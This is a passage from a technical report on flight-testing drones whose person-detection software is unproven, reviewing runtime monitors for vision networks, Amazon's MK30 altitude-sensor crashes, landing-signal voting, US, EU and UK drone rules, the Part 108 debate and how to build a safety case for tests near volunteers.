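In a second test, Dario and colleagues degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness, each at three levels. The heaviest noise made the detector wrong on 81.6 per cent of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, including those the detector got right, which is a sensible response to a broken camera. The OMS monitor caught only 4.7 of the 81.6 percentage points of error, perhaps because the noise disturbed the internal values it relied on. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong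 on 38.6 per cent of images, and the OOD monitor caught only 6 percentage points of that.

Dario and colleagues accept frequent rejections of corrupted images because such images are rare. That is reasonable for a camera fault, but fog can last for hours and affect every aircraft in the area. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical systems.

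Monitoring a person detector may be even harder. Every test image contained exactly one runway, so an output without one was always an error, whereas a person detector should find no one over an empty lawn. The OMS monitor in the experiment examined the values behind each box the detector drew, so it would have no box to examine for a person the detector missed completely.

### When perception is itself the safeguard

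In some emergencies, an aircraft uses perception to reduce the danger caused by another failure. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes a drone that develops a fault over a city. By default, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute immediately. Alternatively, it can use its camera to find a better landing place nearby and fly there before opening the parachute.

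The software started with a single image taken from a height of about 50 metres. A neural network labelled every pixel as one of eight categories, including road, building, tree, low vegetation and human. The software then looked for spots with no road, car or building within a safety radius of at least 2 metres, and ranked them. A monitor checked the best spot first and moved on to the next if it rejected that one. If it rejected them all, the drone opened its parachute where it was.

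Processing the full image took about a minute, so the network worked on a smaller copy. The simplest monitor ran the same network again at full resolution, but only on the area around the proposed spot. A second monitor also rejected the spot if the network could not clearly classify pixels as, for example, tree or road. A third ran the network ten times with parts of it randomly switched off, and treated variation in the outputs as a sign of uncertainty.

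Guerin and colleagues tested the system on 70 labelled images and scored the danger of each landing spot from 0 to 1. Without a monitor, the software's choices were on average 0.50 less dangerous than opening the parachute immediately. With the full-resolution check, they were 0.65 less dangerous. The check rejected 82 per cent of the unsafe spots and 11 per cent of the safe ones.

A more cautious monitor did not make the landing safer. Adding the rule for uncertain pixels raised the share of unsafe spots rejected to 90 per cent, but the overall improvement fell slightly, to 0.63. The monitor also rejected more safe spots, which left the drone with a worse choice or the default parachute. Breaking off an approach during a test does little harm if the aircraft is healthy, but a failing drone may not be able to try again.

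Running the network ten times added almost nothing to the improvement and took 35 seconds per image, compared with 2 seconds for the full-resolution check. A drone with a failing battery may not be able to hover for that long. The whole system's improvement fell to 0.43 in simulated fog and 0.35 with motion blur. In the blurred images, the full-resolution check rejected half of the safe spots.

These results do not show that the system would avoid people. Guerin and colleagues assumed that a parachute makes the impact survivable, so they treated roads, where a falling drone could cause a traffic accident, as the greater danger. Their formula would give a danger score of 0.17 to a spot completely covered with people, 0.5 to treetops, and 1 to any spot containing a piece of road. A team testing near people would need to change these values. The experiment tested only the choice of landing spot,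 not whether a damaged drone could reach it.

Guerin and two colleagues concluded in 2022 that existing monitors were not robust enough to ensure the safety of critical systems. The same three researchers co-wrote the 2026 runway study, which reached a similar conclusion. Meanwhile, Amazon's MK30 drones already use perception to guide contingency landings in commercial service.

Perception doesn't need to be as reliable in an emergency as in an ordinary landing test. If a drone is about to come down over a city anyway, a detector that is right most of the time can improve the outcome. But a healthy drone near a test participant could stay in the air, so relying on the same detector to descend introduces a danger. A good result in an emergency study is therefore weak evidence that a closed-loop test near people would be safe.

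### NASA's monitoring framework

Slagel and colleagues built a prototype monitoring framework for the Aerial AId project, whose filming flights had shown how often ordinary detectors miss people seen from above. Engineers could plug in different detectors and monitors, and the software ran them in parallel on a computer small enough for a drone. The team tested it with a YOLO network trained to find pedestrians and cars in aerial images.

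The framework processed video in blocks of ten frames so that a monitor could check for changes over time. Two to four blocks could wait in the queue. At 30 frames a second, four blocks hold 1.3 seconds of video, and a drone descending at 2 m/s covers 2.7 metres in that time. A team using such a framework to stop a descent would have to include this delay in its safety distances.

From each block, the software extracted features of the image, such as blur, shadow and rain streaks, and features of each detection, such as the size of its box and its distance from the edge of the image. It fed these into Bayesian neural networks, which have a range of possible values for each parameter instead of one fixed value, and so can produce many outputs for the same input. If the outputs vary widely, the prediction is uncertain.

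The team tried three such networks. One estimated how accurately the detector had placed the box, another estimated the chance that the label was right, and the third combined both in a single score:

calibrated confidence = overlap × 1 if the label is right, or × 0 if it is wrong

A box with an overlap of 0.8 with the true box scores 0.8 if its label is right and 0 if it is wrong. In flight nobody knows the true box or label, so the network has to predict this score from the features. The operator saw a combined uncertainty value next to the detector's own confidence. The colour of the box showed how uncertain the label was, and its transparency showed how uncertain the position was.

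The team also proposed several simpler monitors, such as one that compares the size of a detection with the drone's height. In one example, the detector reports a person 100 pixels long from 300 feet. If the camera points straight down, has a 70-degree field of view and produces images 4,000 pixels wide, those 100 pixels cover 3.2 metres on the ground, which is too long for a person. This check is useful because the height comes from a sensor other than the camera. Other proposed monitors would look for labels that keep changing, people who appear for only a few frames, or overexposed images.

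Most of these proposals examine detections the detector has already made. The size check can expose a car labelled as a person, but it cannot find a person the detector missed. Some of the other checks could help indirectly, since a washed-out image or a detection that comes and goes is a reason to distrust an output that shows empty ground.

The framework was never tested in flight. The team ran it on recorded video, including a clip in which the detector labelled a restaurant sign as a pedestrian, and interns tried it on a live video feed in summer 2025. The team had planned a flight demonstration over a mock emergency for the second year, but NASA closed the project after nine months because the wider programme that funded it was ending. By then the team had implemented only a few of the monitors and had not connected the framework to the project's own detector of people and their posture.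 The project produced a design that other teams can use, but no evidence that these monitors would protect anyone during a flight.

### Two drones that registered a landing in the air

Amazon's test crashes of 16 December 2024 involved a measurement that is much easier to check than the output of a person detector. According to Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal, the first MK30 dropped its package at a mock house on the Pendleton range shortly before 10 a.m. and flew back to its landing pad. As it began to land, its software wrongly registered that it was already on the ground and stopped all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, the same thing happened to a second MK30 at 183 feet.

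No takeover could have stopped the drones from falling once their motors were off. The closed test site protected the public by keeping people away from where the drones fell.

*AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, RecallCheck's copy of the NTSB accident record (WPR25LA063), gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of power in flight. Accounts differ on what caused the wrong readings and on whether an older design would have prevented the crashes.

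Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, explained that the update had made the lidar sensors more sensitive to rain, but FLYING reports that the agency's final report found no rain. The copied record lists visual conditions, meaning weather clear enough to fly by sight, which does not rule out light rain.

**Landing switches.** Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which were pushed in when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the software confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Amazon left the switches out of the MK30, and three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an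 accident. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors.

The disagreement about rain affects what a test team should learn from the crashes. A ban on flying in rain would prevent a repeat if rain caused the false readings, but would have made no difference if there was no rain. A second height measurement could have exposed the error in either case, without anyone having to predict its cause.

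Amazon reported in 2025 that dust could also interfere with an altitude sensor in extremely rare cases, although this had not caused a safety event in service. It paused deliveries while it changed the drones. According to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, the FAA approved on 12 March 2025 a test plan covering the altitude-sensing updates. Amazon says the MK30 now uses multiple sensor inputs so that a single wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but it declined to explain how the inputs work together.

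The OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), a computer-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction". The more detailed accounts describe wrong lidar height readings, and none shows that a learned model was at fault. The crashes are still relevant because a learned detector, like the lidar, can give a definite wrong answer while all the equipment appears to be working.

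### Independent confirmation

Extra sensors help only if the software requires them to agree. In the developmental test described in the first section, the Aurora PAV's motors went to idle during an automatic landing even though the aircraft had squat switches. The NTSB found that its software registered a landing if either the switches closed or the flight controller measured a sudden change in acceleration. Strong airframe vibration produced such a change while the aircraft was still airborne. The aircraft also had a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, but the landing software did not use it to detect the ground in that test.

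The table compares three ways to combine landing signals, assuming that each signal is wrong once in 1,000 landings and that the errors are independent.

| Rule | Motors stop in the air | Motors keep running after landing |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two signals is enough | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both of two signals must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| At least two of three must agree | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

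Requiring both signals to agree protects people under the aircraft but makes the propellers more likely to keep turning after landing, when someone may walk up to the aircraft. The MK27's two-out-of-three rule protects against both errors. The figures are much worse if one cause can affect several sensors, as dust might affect two lidars of the same type.

Most drones also estimate their height from air pressure, so a team could add a simple check without new hardware. The autopilot would not register a landing while that estimate is more than 10 metres above the pad. Even with a large error, the estimate would still distinguish the ground from a height of 217 feet. Runtime assurance is easiest in cases like this, where two different sensors can measure the same quantity.

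Confirming that nobody is on the ground takes more effort. Guerin and colleagues' full-resolution check was the most useful of their monitors because it gave the network more detail, but it used the same camera and network, so some errors could affect both the original result and the check. A thermal camera provides more independent evidence. Slagel and colleagues planned to add one to detect body heat, even in darkness and smoke. From 100 feet, the camera they chose could reliably identify people only within an area of about 31 by 25 metres. On a hot day, sunlit ground can also be as warm as a person.

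Unlike a delivery company, a test team knows who is taking part, so it can give each participant a satellite tracker and stop the descent whenever the drone comes within 10 metres of one, regardless of what the detector reports. If the measured positions of the drone and the tracker are each off by up to 3 metres, the real distance could be as little as 4 metres, so the drone has to be slow enough to stop within that distance. The team can also use the tracker data to identify every participant the detector missed and measure its errors directly. The trackers do not protect someone who enters the field without one, so the test still needs an observer watching the ground.

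## What aviation authorities require

A careful test team keeps an observer on the field and a pilot at the controls, but how much of this is compulsory depends on the law. General drone rules in the United States, Europe and Britain regulate the flight as a whole, including whether someone can intervene, how close people may be to the aircraft, and how much evidence the operator must supply. They do not limit how often a person detector may miss someone, and guidance on machine learning is separate.

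### Whether someone must be able to intervene

In the United States, most small drones fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers aircraft weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). It requires a remote pilot who holds an FAA certificate and can direct the aircraft well enough to keep the flight within the rules. Under FAA guidance, the pilot can do this by steering by hand or by sending an automated aircraft commands such as climb, return or land now. Part 107 therefore allows a closed-loop test if the pilot can send such commands and the aircraft carries them out.

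The pilot or a visual observer must also be able to see the drone throughout the flight, without binoculars or a camera, well enough to know where it is heading and whether it is endangering anyone. Each pilot may fly only one drone at a time. The FAA can waive the line-of-sight rule and the one-drone limit for a particular operation, but the list of requirements it can waive does not include the rule that the pilot must be able to direct the aircraft.

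The EU's open category, which covers low-risk flights that need no individual approval, excludes autonomous operations, defined as those in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. A lost link does not by itself make a flight autonomous. Operators can seek approval for autonomous operations in the specific category, where, according to SORA, highly automated operations may leave the pilot unable to intervene. Britain kept the EU's definition of autonomous operations when it left the EU.

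These rules depend on whether the pilot can intervene, and a pilot legally counts as able to intervene even if the takeover would be too slow to prevent a collision. The team therefore has to set speeds and distances from its own measured takeover times.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed different rules, called Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight. They would cover flight testing as well as package delivery, farming and surveying, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. A flight coordinator would replace the remote pilot. The coordinator would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, but would not need a pilot certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation.

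According to the proposal's preamble, quoted in a DroneXL guide (2025), the coordinator could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to send simple commands, such as a change of speed, height or heading, but the design could not rely on a joystick for manual control. An aircraft would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one, so the FAA could accept an aircraft that flies with nobody monitoring it.

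Part 108 is not yet in force. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule, and the White House office that reviews regulations still had it the next day, as Ryan reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, a US team testing a small drone beyond visual line of sight usually needs a waiver from Part 107. The proposed rule would end new waivers of this kind.

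### How close people may be

Part 107 restricts flight over people but sets no minimum horizontal distance from them. A drone may fly over someone who is directly participating in the operation, or who is under a roof or in a stationary vehicle that gives reasonable protection. It may fly over anyone else only if it qualifies for one of four categories. A drone could pass 2 metres to the side of a bystander without breaking the overhead restriction, although the pilot must still ensure that a loss of control would not create an undue hazard.

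The lightest category covers drones that weigh up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and have no exposed propellers that could cut skin. Drones in the next two categories must not cause an injury more severe than a rigid object would by transferring 11 or 25 foot-pounds (15 or 34 joules) of energy, respectively. The last category is for drones with an airworthiness certificate.

A 5-kilogram drone in free fall has 15 joules of energy after dropping 0.3 metres and 34 joules after 0.7 metres. Not all of that energy passes into a person it hits, because the drone may break or glance off, but a drone of this weight would still be hard to qualify under either injury limit.

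European rules for the open category set distances according to the drone's weight. The distances apply only to uninvolved people.

| Subcategory | Drone | Uninvolved people |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Under 900 g | No planned flight over them; drones under 250 g may fly over them but not over crowds |
| A2 | Under 4 kg | At least 30 m away, or 5 m in a mode that limits speed to 3 m/s |
| A3 | Under 25 kg | None in the area that the flight could endanger, and at least 150 m from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas |

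The 5-metre distance is enough only if the pilot reacts quickly when the drone is heading towards someone. At 3 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s², the drone stops in 3.9 metres if the pilot reacts in 1 second, but in 11.4 metres if the takeover takes 3.5 seconds. A closed-loop test could therefore comply with the distance in A2 and still leave the pilot too little room to stop.

Under the Part 108 proposal, restrictions on drone flights over people would tighten as population density rises through five categories. Drones could not fly over large outdoor gatherings such as concerts or crowded parks. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, explains that the FAA would assess density using LandScan USA, a population dataset from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

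Drone companies and infrastructure operators objected to this approach, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of public comments, *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). They argued that a mine or construction site with controlled access can be safe even in a densely populated area, and that the FAA should give credit for geofences, access control and parachutes. The same objection applies to a closed test field near a town. SORA gives such a field credit as a controlled ground area, then assesses the town separately when setting containment requirements.

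### What evidence American operators need

A drone flying under Part 107 needs no airworthiness certificate. The remote pilot must pass a knowledge test, but not a flying test, and must check before each flight that the drone is in a safe condition. The FAA does not have to review the perception system, so for an experimental drone, the test team decides almost entirely on its own whether the software is ready.

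An applicant for a waiver describes the operation and explains how it would remain safe without the rule in question. The FAA can grant the waiver if it finds that the operation can be safe under the waiver's terms, and may add conditions. For a flight over test participants, the application would have to explain what protects them if the detector misses someone. The detector's success rate would be weak evidence unless the team had measured it over thousands of representative trials.

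Aircraft over the Part 107 weight limit, such as Amazon's MK30, which weighs up to 82 pounds, need another form of approval. One option is an experimental certificate, which the FAA issues for purposes such as research and development. The applicant states the purpose of the experiment, how many flights it is expected to need or how long it should last, and where the flights will take place. The FAA then sets operating limits, which usually keep the aircraft away from densely populated areas unless the agency gives specific permission. The certificate allows research on an aircraft that has not met the usual airworthiness standards, so it is not evidence that the aircraft's perception works.

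Some heavier drones fly under exemptions instead. Public agencies have their own arrangements, under which they may take on more of the responsibility for showing that an aircraft is fit to fly.

Part 108 would require a permit for lower-risk operations, including flight testing, and a certificate for higher-risk ones. Permits would last two years, according to DroneXL's guide. The FAA would review higher-risk operations more thoroughly and require a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks. Every operator would also need approval for its flight area, and would have to show adequate radio coverage and have procedures for a lost link.

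Manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry standards that the FAA accepts, instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates. Nilsson notes that equipment would have to be properly installed and working, except in certain permitted flight tests. A test team should check whether the final version of that exception allows the team to keep a handheld controller for takeovers.

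Operators would also have to report events such as unplanned landings, loss of control and damage above $500. These reports could reveal failures across many fleets, but the FAA's fact sheet does not list takeovers that end in a normal landing. If a coordinator stops a drone just before it descends onto someone, the FAA might never learn about the most informative event of the day. Test teams should record such takeovers whether or not the rules require it.

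### How SORA decides how much evidence is enough

In Europe, a flight that does not fit the open category normally belongs in the specific category. The operator then needs approval, but can submit a declaration instead for some standard operations. Operations with higher risks, such as carrying passengers, belong in the certified category, whose rules resemble those for crewed aircraft.

SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The operator starts with a ground risk class based on the drone's size and speed and the population density below. The operator can then lower the class with measures that reduce the number of people at risk or the severity of an impact. The final ground risk class and the risk of meeting other aircraft together determine the SAIL.

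The next table applies to a drone up to 1 metre across with a maximum speed of 25 m/s, flown where the air risk is low and with no measures to reduce the ground risk. Air risk is typically low below 150 metres in uncontrolled airspace over countryside.

| People per square kilometre | Ground risk class | SAIL | Highest assumed rate of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | II | 1 in 100 hours |
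| Fewer than 5 | 2 | II | 1 in 100 hours |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | II | 1 in 100 hours |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | III | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | IV | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | V | 1 in 100,000 hours |

A simple calculation shows how the rate relates to the target. Suppose a crash would kill anyone within an area of 6.5 square metres, and the drone flies over ground with 100 people per square kilometre. On average, there are 0.00065 people in the crash area. With one loss of control in 1,000 hours, and assuming that every one ends in a crash, the expected rate is:

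0.00065 × 0.001 per hour = 0.00000065 deaths per hour, or 0.65 per million hours

This meets the target, but the calculation assumes that the crash point is independent of where people are. That is reasonable for a motor failure during a delivery flight, but not for a drone meant to approach people, or for a detector that misclassifies a person as clear ground and so directs the drone towards them.

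The SAIL also determines how thoroughly the operator must meet a set of safety objectives, which cover the aircraft, its maintenance, outside services, the weather and the crew. SORA calls this thoroughness "robustness" and divides it into integrity, which is how much safety a measure provides, and assurance, which is how well the operator can prove it. At low assurance, the operator generally declares that it has met the objective. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, such as test results, and high assurance usually requires a competent third party to check it.

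The weaker part determines the overall robustness. If a team has excellent takeover training but can only declare that it exists, the training has low robustness. The table shows the robustness that SORA requires for the objectives on procedures, crew and human error.

| Objective | SAIL II | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures that the team has defined, validated and follows | Medium | High |
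| A trained crew with recent practice | Low | Medium |
| Coordination between crew members | Low | Medium |
| A crew that is fit to operate | Low | Medium |
| Automatic protection against commands that would exceed the flight envelope | Not required | Medium |
| Safe recovery from human error | Not required | Medium |
| Displays and controls that suit the task | Low | Medium |

At SAIL II, the operator does not have to show the authority how the aircraft recovers from human error. Yet this objective is the most relevant to the PW Orca accident, in which a switch left at "disarm" shut down the motors in flight. A test team has good reason to meet it voluntarily, because experimental software and frequent takeovers give the crew more chances to make mistakes than routine flights do.

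The requirements for aircraft design are also light at SAIL II. An operator can obtain approval without showing that the perception system meets a software standard, if the procedures, containment and other measures satisfy the authority. This makes early testing possible, but the approval provides very little evidence of how well the detector works.

### Where British rules differ

Britain started with the EU's rules and has kept many of the same limits. For heavier drones in the open category, the CAA sets a clearer minimum distance from uninvolved people than the EU's A3 rules do. Pilots must keep the drone at least 50 metres away horizontally, and if it flies higher than 50 metres, the distance must be at least equal to its height.

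The CAA introduced its own version of SORA 2.5 in April 2025, five months before EASA published its adaptation. The CAA's version replaced a system in which operators wrote their own safety cases. It uses the same SAIL scale as EASA's but also lets manufacturers obtain a mark showing that a drone's design meets the requirements for a given SAIL. Operators who buy that drone do not have to prove its design again. The mark is less useful to a developer whose software changes every week, because the evidence applies to a particular configuration.

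### One test under American and European rules

Suppose a team wants to fly a 5-kilogram drone, 1 metre across, that uses a person detector to choose where to land. The test takes place in a closed rural field, in sight of a safety pilot who can take over at any time. Four adults have agreed to take part and have been fully briefed. They will stand, sit and lie on the ground while the drone looks for a clear spot.

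In the United States, the drone is light enough to fly under Part 107, so the team does not need to ask the FAA first if it stays below 400 feet and outside controlled airspace. The four participants are a problem, however, because FAA guidance treats people as directly participating if they help carry out the flight, such as the pilot, observers and other crew needed for safety. Someone lying on the grass as a target for the detector probably does not qualify, even with a briefing and a signed consent form.

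The drone may not fly over the participants without a waiver. If the detector misses one of them and the planner picks that spot, the error under test also makes the drone break the rules. The team can prevent this with a software boundary around each participant that does not depend on the detector, but then the drone cannot approach from directly above, where the detector may be weakest. To test that view, the team could use a dummy or apply for a waiver.

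Consent and briefing matter more in Europe. If the four participants qualify as involved persons, the flight may fit subcategory A3 and need no individual approval. The field must be at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas, and the drone must stay within 120 metres of the ground. A prototype without an official class mark must also count as built for the team's own use. The flight is not autonomous, because the pilot can intervene, even though the detector influences where the drone lands.

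In Europe, a flight in which a participant lies face down may not fit subcategory A3, because the authority could decide that someone who cannot watch the drone is uninvolved. The team could give the person a clear view of the drone and an easy way to move, or use a dummy for that pose.

If the field is too close to houses for A3, the team needs approval through SORA. If only involved persons are in the controlled ground area, the drone has a ground risk class of 1 and, when air risk is low, a SAIL of II. The nearby houses may still raise the containment requirements. Without a controlled ground area, the same drone would start at class 4 and SAIL III where there are 50 to 500 people per square kilometre.

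SORA's target does not count involved persons, so the low SAIL does not mean that the participants are safe. Suppose the drone loses control once in 100 hours, the highest rate assumed at SAIL II, and hits a participant in one in ten of those events. It would then hit a participant once every 1,000 flight hours on average, which is a chance of about 2 per cent over a 20-hour test series.

The American rule is stricter about flight over volunteers, while the European rules rely more on consent and the operator's procedures. Neither requires the team to show how often its detector misses someone lying on the ground. The team therefore has to protect the volunteers as if the detector could miss any of them, particularly where the law lets the team fly without prior approval.

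If the team later moved the test beyond visual line of sight, the American requirements would change most under Part 108. The team would need a flight-test permit and approval for the area, and a flight coordinator might replace the remote pilot. In Europe, the flight would no longer qualify for the open category, but the team could still use SORA with a remote pilot who has full manual control.

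### The dispute over the flight coordinator

In the preamble, as quoted by DroneXL, the FAA argues that the pilot's role has shrunk as drones have become more automated and the industry has come to rely more on technology and less on human intervention. It therefore proposes to make the organisation responsible for safe operation and to drop the pilot certificate requirement. The coordinator would need five hours of experience on the same make and model within the previous 12 months.

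The industry association AUVSI supports a permanent rule because the current system of waivers and exemptions has made it hard to expand (*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*). On the day the FAA missed its deadline, AUVSI called for the rule's publication and for a way to move existing waiver holders to the new system. AUVSI is arguing for routine approval, which does not by itself require the FAA to remove manual control.

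Many companies object to that part of the proposal. DLA Piper reports that industry groups and operators consider human intervention a safety backstop and fear the rule would ground operations that rely on skilled pilots. The drone software company Aloft told the FAA that most current flights beyond visual line of sight combine automation with human control. The drone company DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot and considers the new coordinator role too vague.

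Groups representing aviation workers and drone pilots focus on qualifications. In *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions that includes the airline pilots' union, asks for training and certification equivalent to commercial pilots'. It argues that many of a pilot's responsibilities remain when the pilot moves to the ground. It also considers five hours too little, since other commercial operations require at least 25 hours with a check pilot.

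Pilot Institute, a flight training school, makes a more limited proposal that coordinators hold the existing Part 107 certificate with an added rating for autonomous flights, according to DroneXL's report on its comment (2025). It points out that airline dispatchers, who also work on the ground, need certificates and 200 hours of training. It warns that without a common standard, companies could create minimal courses and put poorly trained people in charge.

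The accidents in earlier sections give each side some support. A simple command interface might have prevented the Malloy T150 crash near Lincoln, where the pilot switched to manual mode with the throttle too low. The pilot's lack of flying time on that model also supports the FAA's decision to count experience by make and model. But in a navigation failure like the one over Salisbury Plain, a command to change heading or hold position may be useless, while a pilot who can see the aircraft may still be able to steer it by hand.

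When the perception system misses a person, noticing the error matters more than being able to steer manually. A coordinator who sees the drone descending towards someone could stop it with a hold or climb button, probably faster than by steering. But a coordinator several miles away, who may also be supervising other aircraft, has no direct view of the landing site. A dedicated observer there would provide that view, which a pilot certificate would not.

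Private pilots are concerned that the proposal would often give drones right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. AOPA (2025), which represents aircraft owners and pilots, argues that the pilots of those aircraft cannot reliably avoid drones they cannot see. It cites a 2017 study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, in which the modelled chance of spotting a small drone was well under 10 per cent.

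AOPA wants all drones that fly beyond visual line of sight to detect and avoid every crewed aircraft, including those that do not broadcast. The FAA's proposal would require this only in the controlled airspace around busier airports. Extending the requirement to all airspace would protect more pilots, but drones there would need cameras, radar or other sensors to find aircraft that send no signal. More flights would depend on perception systems, and the FAA would need good evidence that those systems work.

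The FAA argues for a smaller human role on the assumption that the automation is already dependable. A team testing unproven perception cannot assume this, so it has a stronger reason than a delivery company to keep a pilot with full control. A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would add a category for low-risk flights with a certificated remote pilot, who could steer by hand or use simple programmed routes. Open-loop tests would fit this category well. A pilot's intervention matters most in closed-loop tests, but these might not qualify because the perception system changes the route in flight.

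## Does the safety argument hold for unproven perception?

A team that flies an unproven person detector near people usually relies on an argument in which the detector plays no part. It has five premises:

1. The aircraft cannot leave a known area.
2. The people inside that area are few, and each of them is protected or has consented to the risk.
3. Someone or something notices a dangerous error in time.
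4. The means of intervention works and does not share the fault that caused the error.
5. The fallback action is safe at the place where it is triggered.

From these, the team concludes that it does not have to prove the detector reliable before flying. To check this for a particular test, the team can imagine that the detector always reports clear ground. The conclusion holds if the planned flight would still hurt nobody; otherwise, the flight's safety depends on the detector.

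### The aircraft cannot leave a known area

The Alauda Airspeeder shows how this premise can fail: it lost its link, its kill switch did not work, and it flew away.

A test team can do much better without relying on perception. A drone on a 20-metre tether cannot reach a road 50 metres away, however badly its software performs. A separate termination system also protects well if the crew tests it and can tell when it has failed. Engineers can support this premise better than the other four because they can measure an aircraft's position and test a tether's strength. However, containment protects only people outside the area.

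### The people inside are few and protected, or have consented

Having few people in the area makes hitting someone unlikely only if the drone crashes at a random point, as SORA assumes. According to a comment that EASA published after a consultation, one death is expected per 1,000 losses of control at SAIL III. That ratio does not apply to a landing test in which the drone deliberately flies towards people. If one in 20 losses of control killed someone, the test would be 50 times as dangerous per loss of control as SORA assumes.

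Consent makes the risk fairer to impose, but only if the volunteers understand it, and it does not reduce the danger. A detector that found people in 95 per cent of test images may do much worse with someone lying face down, and the team may never have measured that, so it is more honest to tell volunteers to assume the drone cannot detect them. Employees of the developer may also find it hard to refuse, so the team should let them decline without giving a reason.

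Physical protection, such as enclosed propellers or a route that passes to one side, best answers both objections, with consent covering only the remaining risk. A participant can lie face down under a net strong enough to catch the drone, even if the detector misses them on every approach, but the mesh may show up in the images.

### Someone or something notices in time

When the unproven component is perception, the weakest premise of the safety argument is that the crew or a runtime monitor will catch its errors. The crew can easily fail to notice that the system has missed a person, and runtime monitors catch only some of the errors.

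The best reply is to agree on a limit beforehand, such as requiring the drone to hold whenever it is below 8 metres with someone underneath. The pilot, or software that uses the participants' trackers, can then stop the drone without having to recognise the detector's error.

The rule prevents the team from learning what the drone would have done in the last 8 metres above a real person, but the team can use a dummy to find out.

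### The intervention works and does not share the fault

The PW Orca crashed because a controller meant for intervention shut down its motors. The drone that left its area over Salisbury Plain had a shared fault, since the geofence could not contain an aircraft whose navigation was wrong. A sceptic can object that no team will think of every such fault in advance.

The team can find many of them by causing faults on purpose over empty ground. It can switch off satellite navigation, freeze the perception computer or interrupt the video, and try a takeover each time. These tests will not reveal every fault, but trying each switch setting in flight would probably have revealed the Orca's.

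### The fallback is safe where it is triggered

The objection to this premise is that the aircraft may start an otherwise correct action in the wrong place, as two of Amazon's MK30s did in December 2024 when they stopped their motors in the air.

The team can reply by checking each part of the flight beforehand. If a drone is 30 metres to the side of a participant and the way back is clear, it can safely hold or return. If it is 2 metres above someone's head, landing or stopping the motors is dangerous, and holding is safe only while the motors and battery last. The person's safety then depends on an experimental aircraft continuing to work. The team should exclude such positions from the safety envelope unless a net or something similar protects the person.

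### How the premises combine

Suppose a detector sends the drone down towards a participant on 1 approach in 20. The pilot fails to notice in time in 1 of 30 such cases, and the hold command fails in 1 of 100. If these failures are independent, the chance of hitting someone on any one approach is about:

0.05 × (0.033 + 0.010) = 0.0022, or 1 in 460

Over 200 approaches, the chance of hitting someone at least once is about 35 per cent. If the team adds trackers that also trigger a hold and miss 1 case in 100, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,900 per approach and 10 per cent over the series. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the hold command, which both the pilot and the trackers rely on, so a net would help but another way to notice the person would hardly reduce the risk.

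A detector that made the error on 1 approach in 200 would also cut the risk to a tenth. The detector's reliability therefore still matters even when it is left out of a test's safety argument, unless the other protections are nearly perfect.

### How assessors examine such an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The team states an overall claim, such as "this test series is acceptably safe for the participants", and divides it into smaller claims like the five premises. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence and a list of assumptions.

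An assessor looks for ways a claim could be false even if its evidence is true. If a team claims its pilot can stop the drone within two seconds and cites 30 trials, the assessor might ask whether the pilot knew a surprise was coming, whether the team has since changed the software, and whether the trials included a weak radio link.

Under SORA, the operator submits a "comprehensive safety portfolio", a set of documents that show how the operation meets each requirement. If the evidence is not good enough, the operator may have to make the operation less risky, add safeguards, change the design or provide more analysis. EASA warns against using SORA as a checklist. A team that did so could meet every SAIL II requirement without discussing missed detections.

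In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask what an AI system should not be used for, whether its validation covers abnormal and unusual conditions, and whether the expected human role is realistic when something goes wrong. EASA adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The claim that a safety pilot will take over therefore needs evidence, such as measured takeover times.

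### Looking for unsafe commands as well as broken parts

In many traditional methods, analysts look for hazards by asking which parts could break. They can overlook a detector that runs as built but misses someone in a green jacket. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts also look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous even if every part worked.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls the aircraft, which commands each controller gives and what feedback it receives. For each command, they look for the four ways it could be unsafe that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) describe in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*. The table applies all four to a landing test.

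| The command is unsafe if | Planner's "descend" | Pilot's "hold" |
|---|---|---|
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | Someone is underneath | The drone is above someone and its battery is nearly empty |
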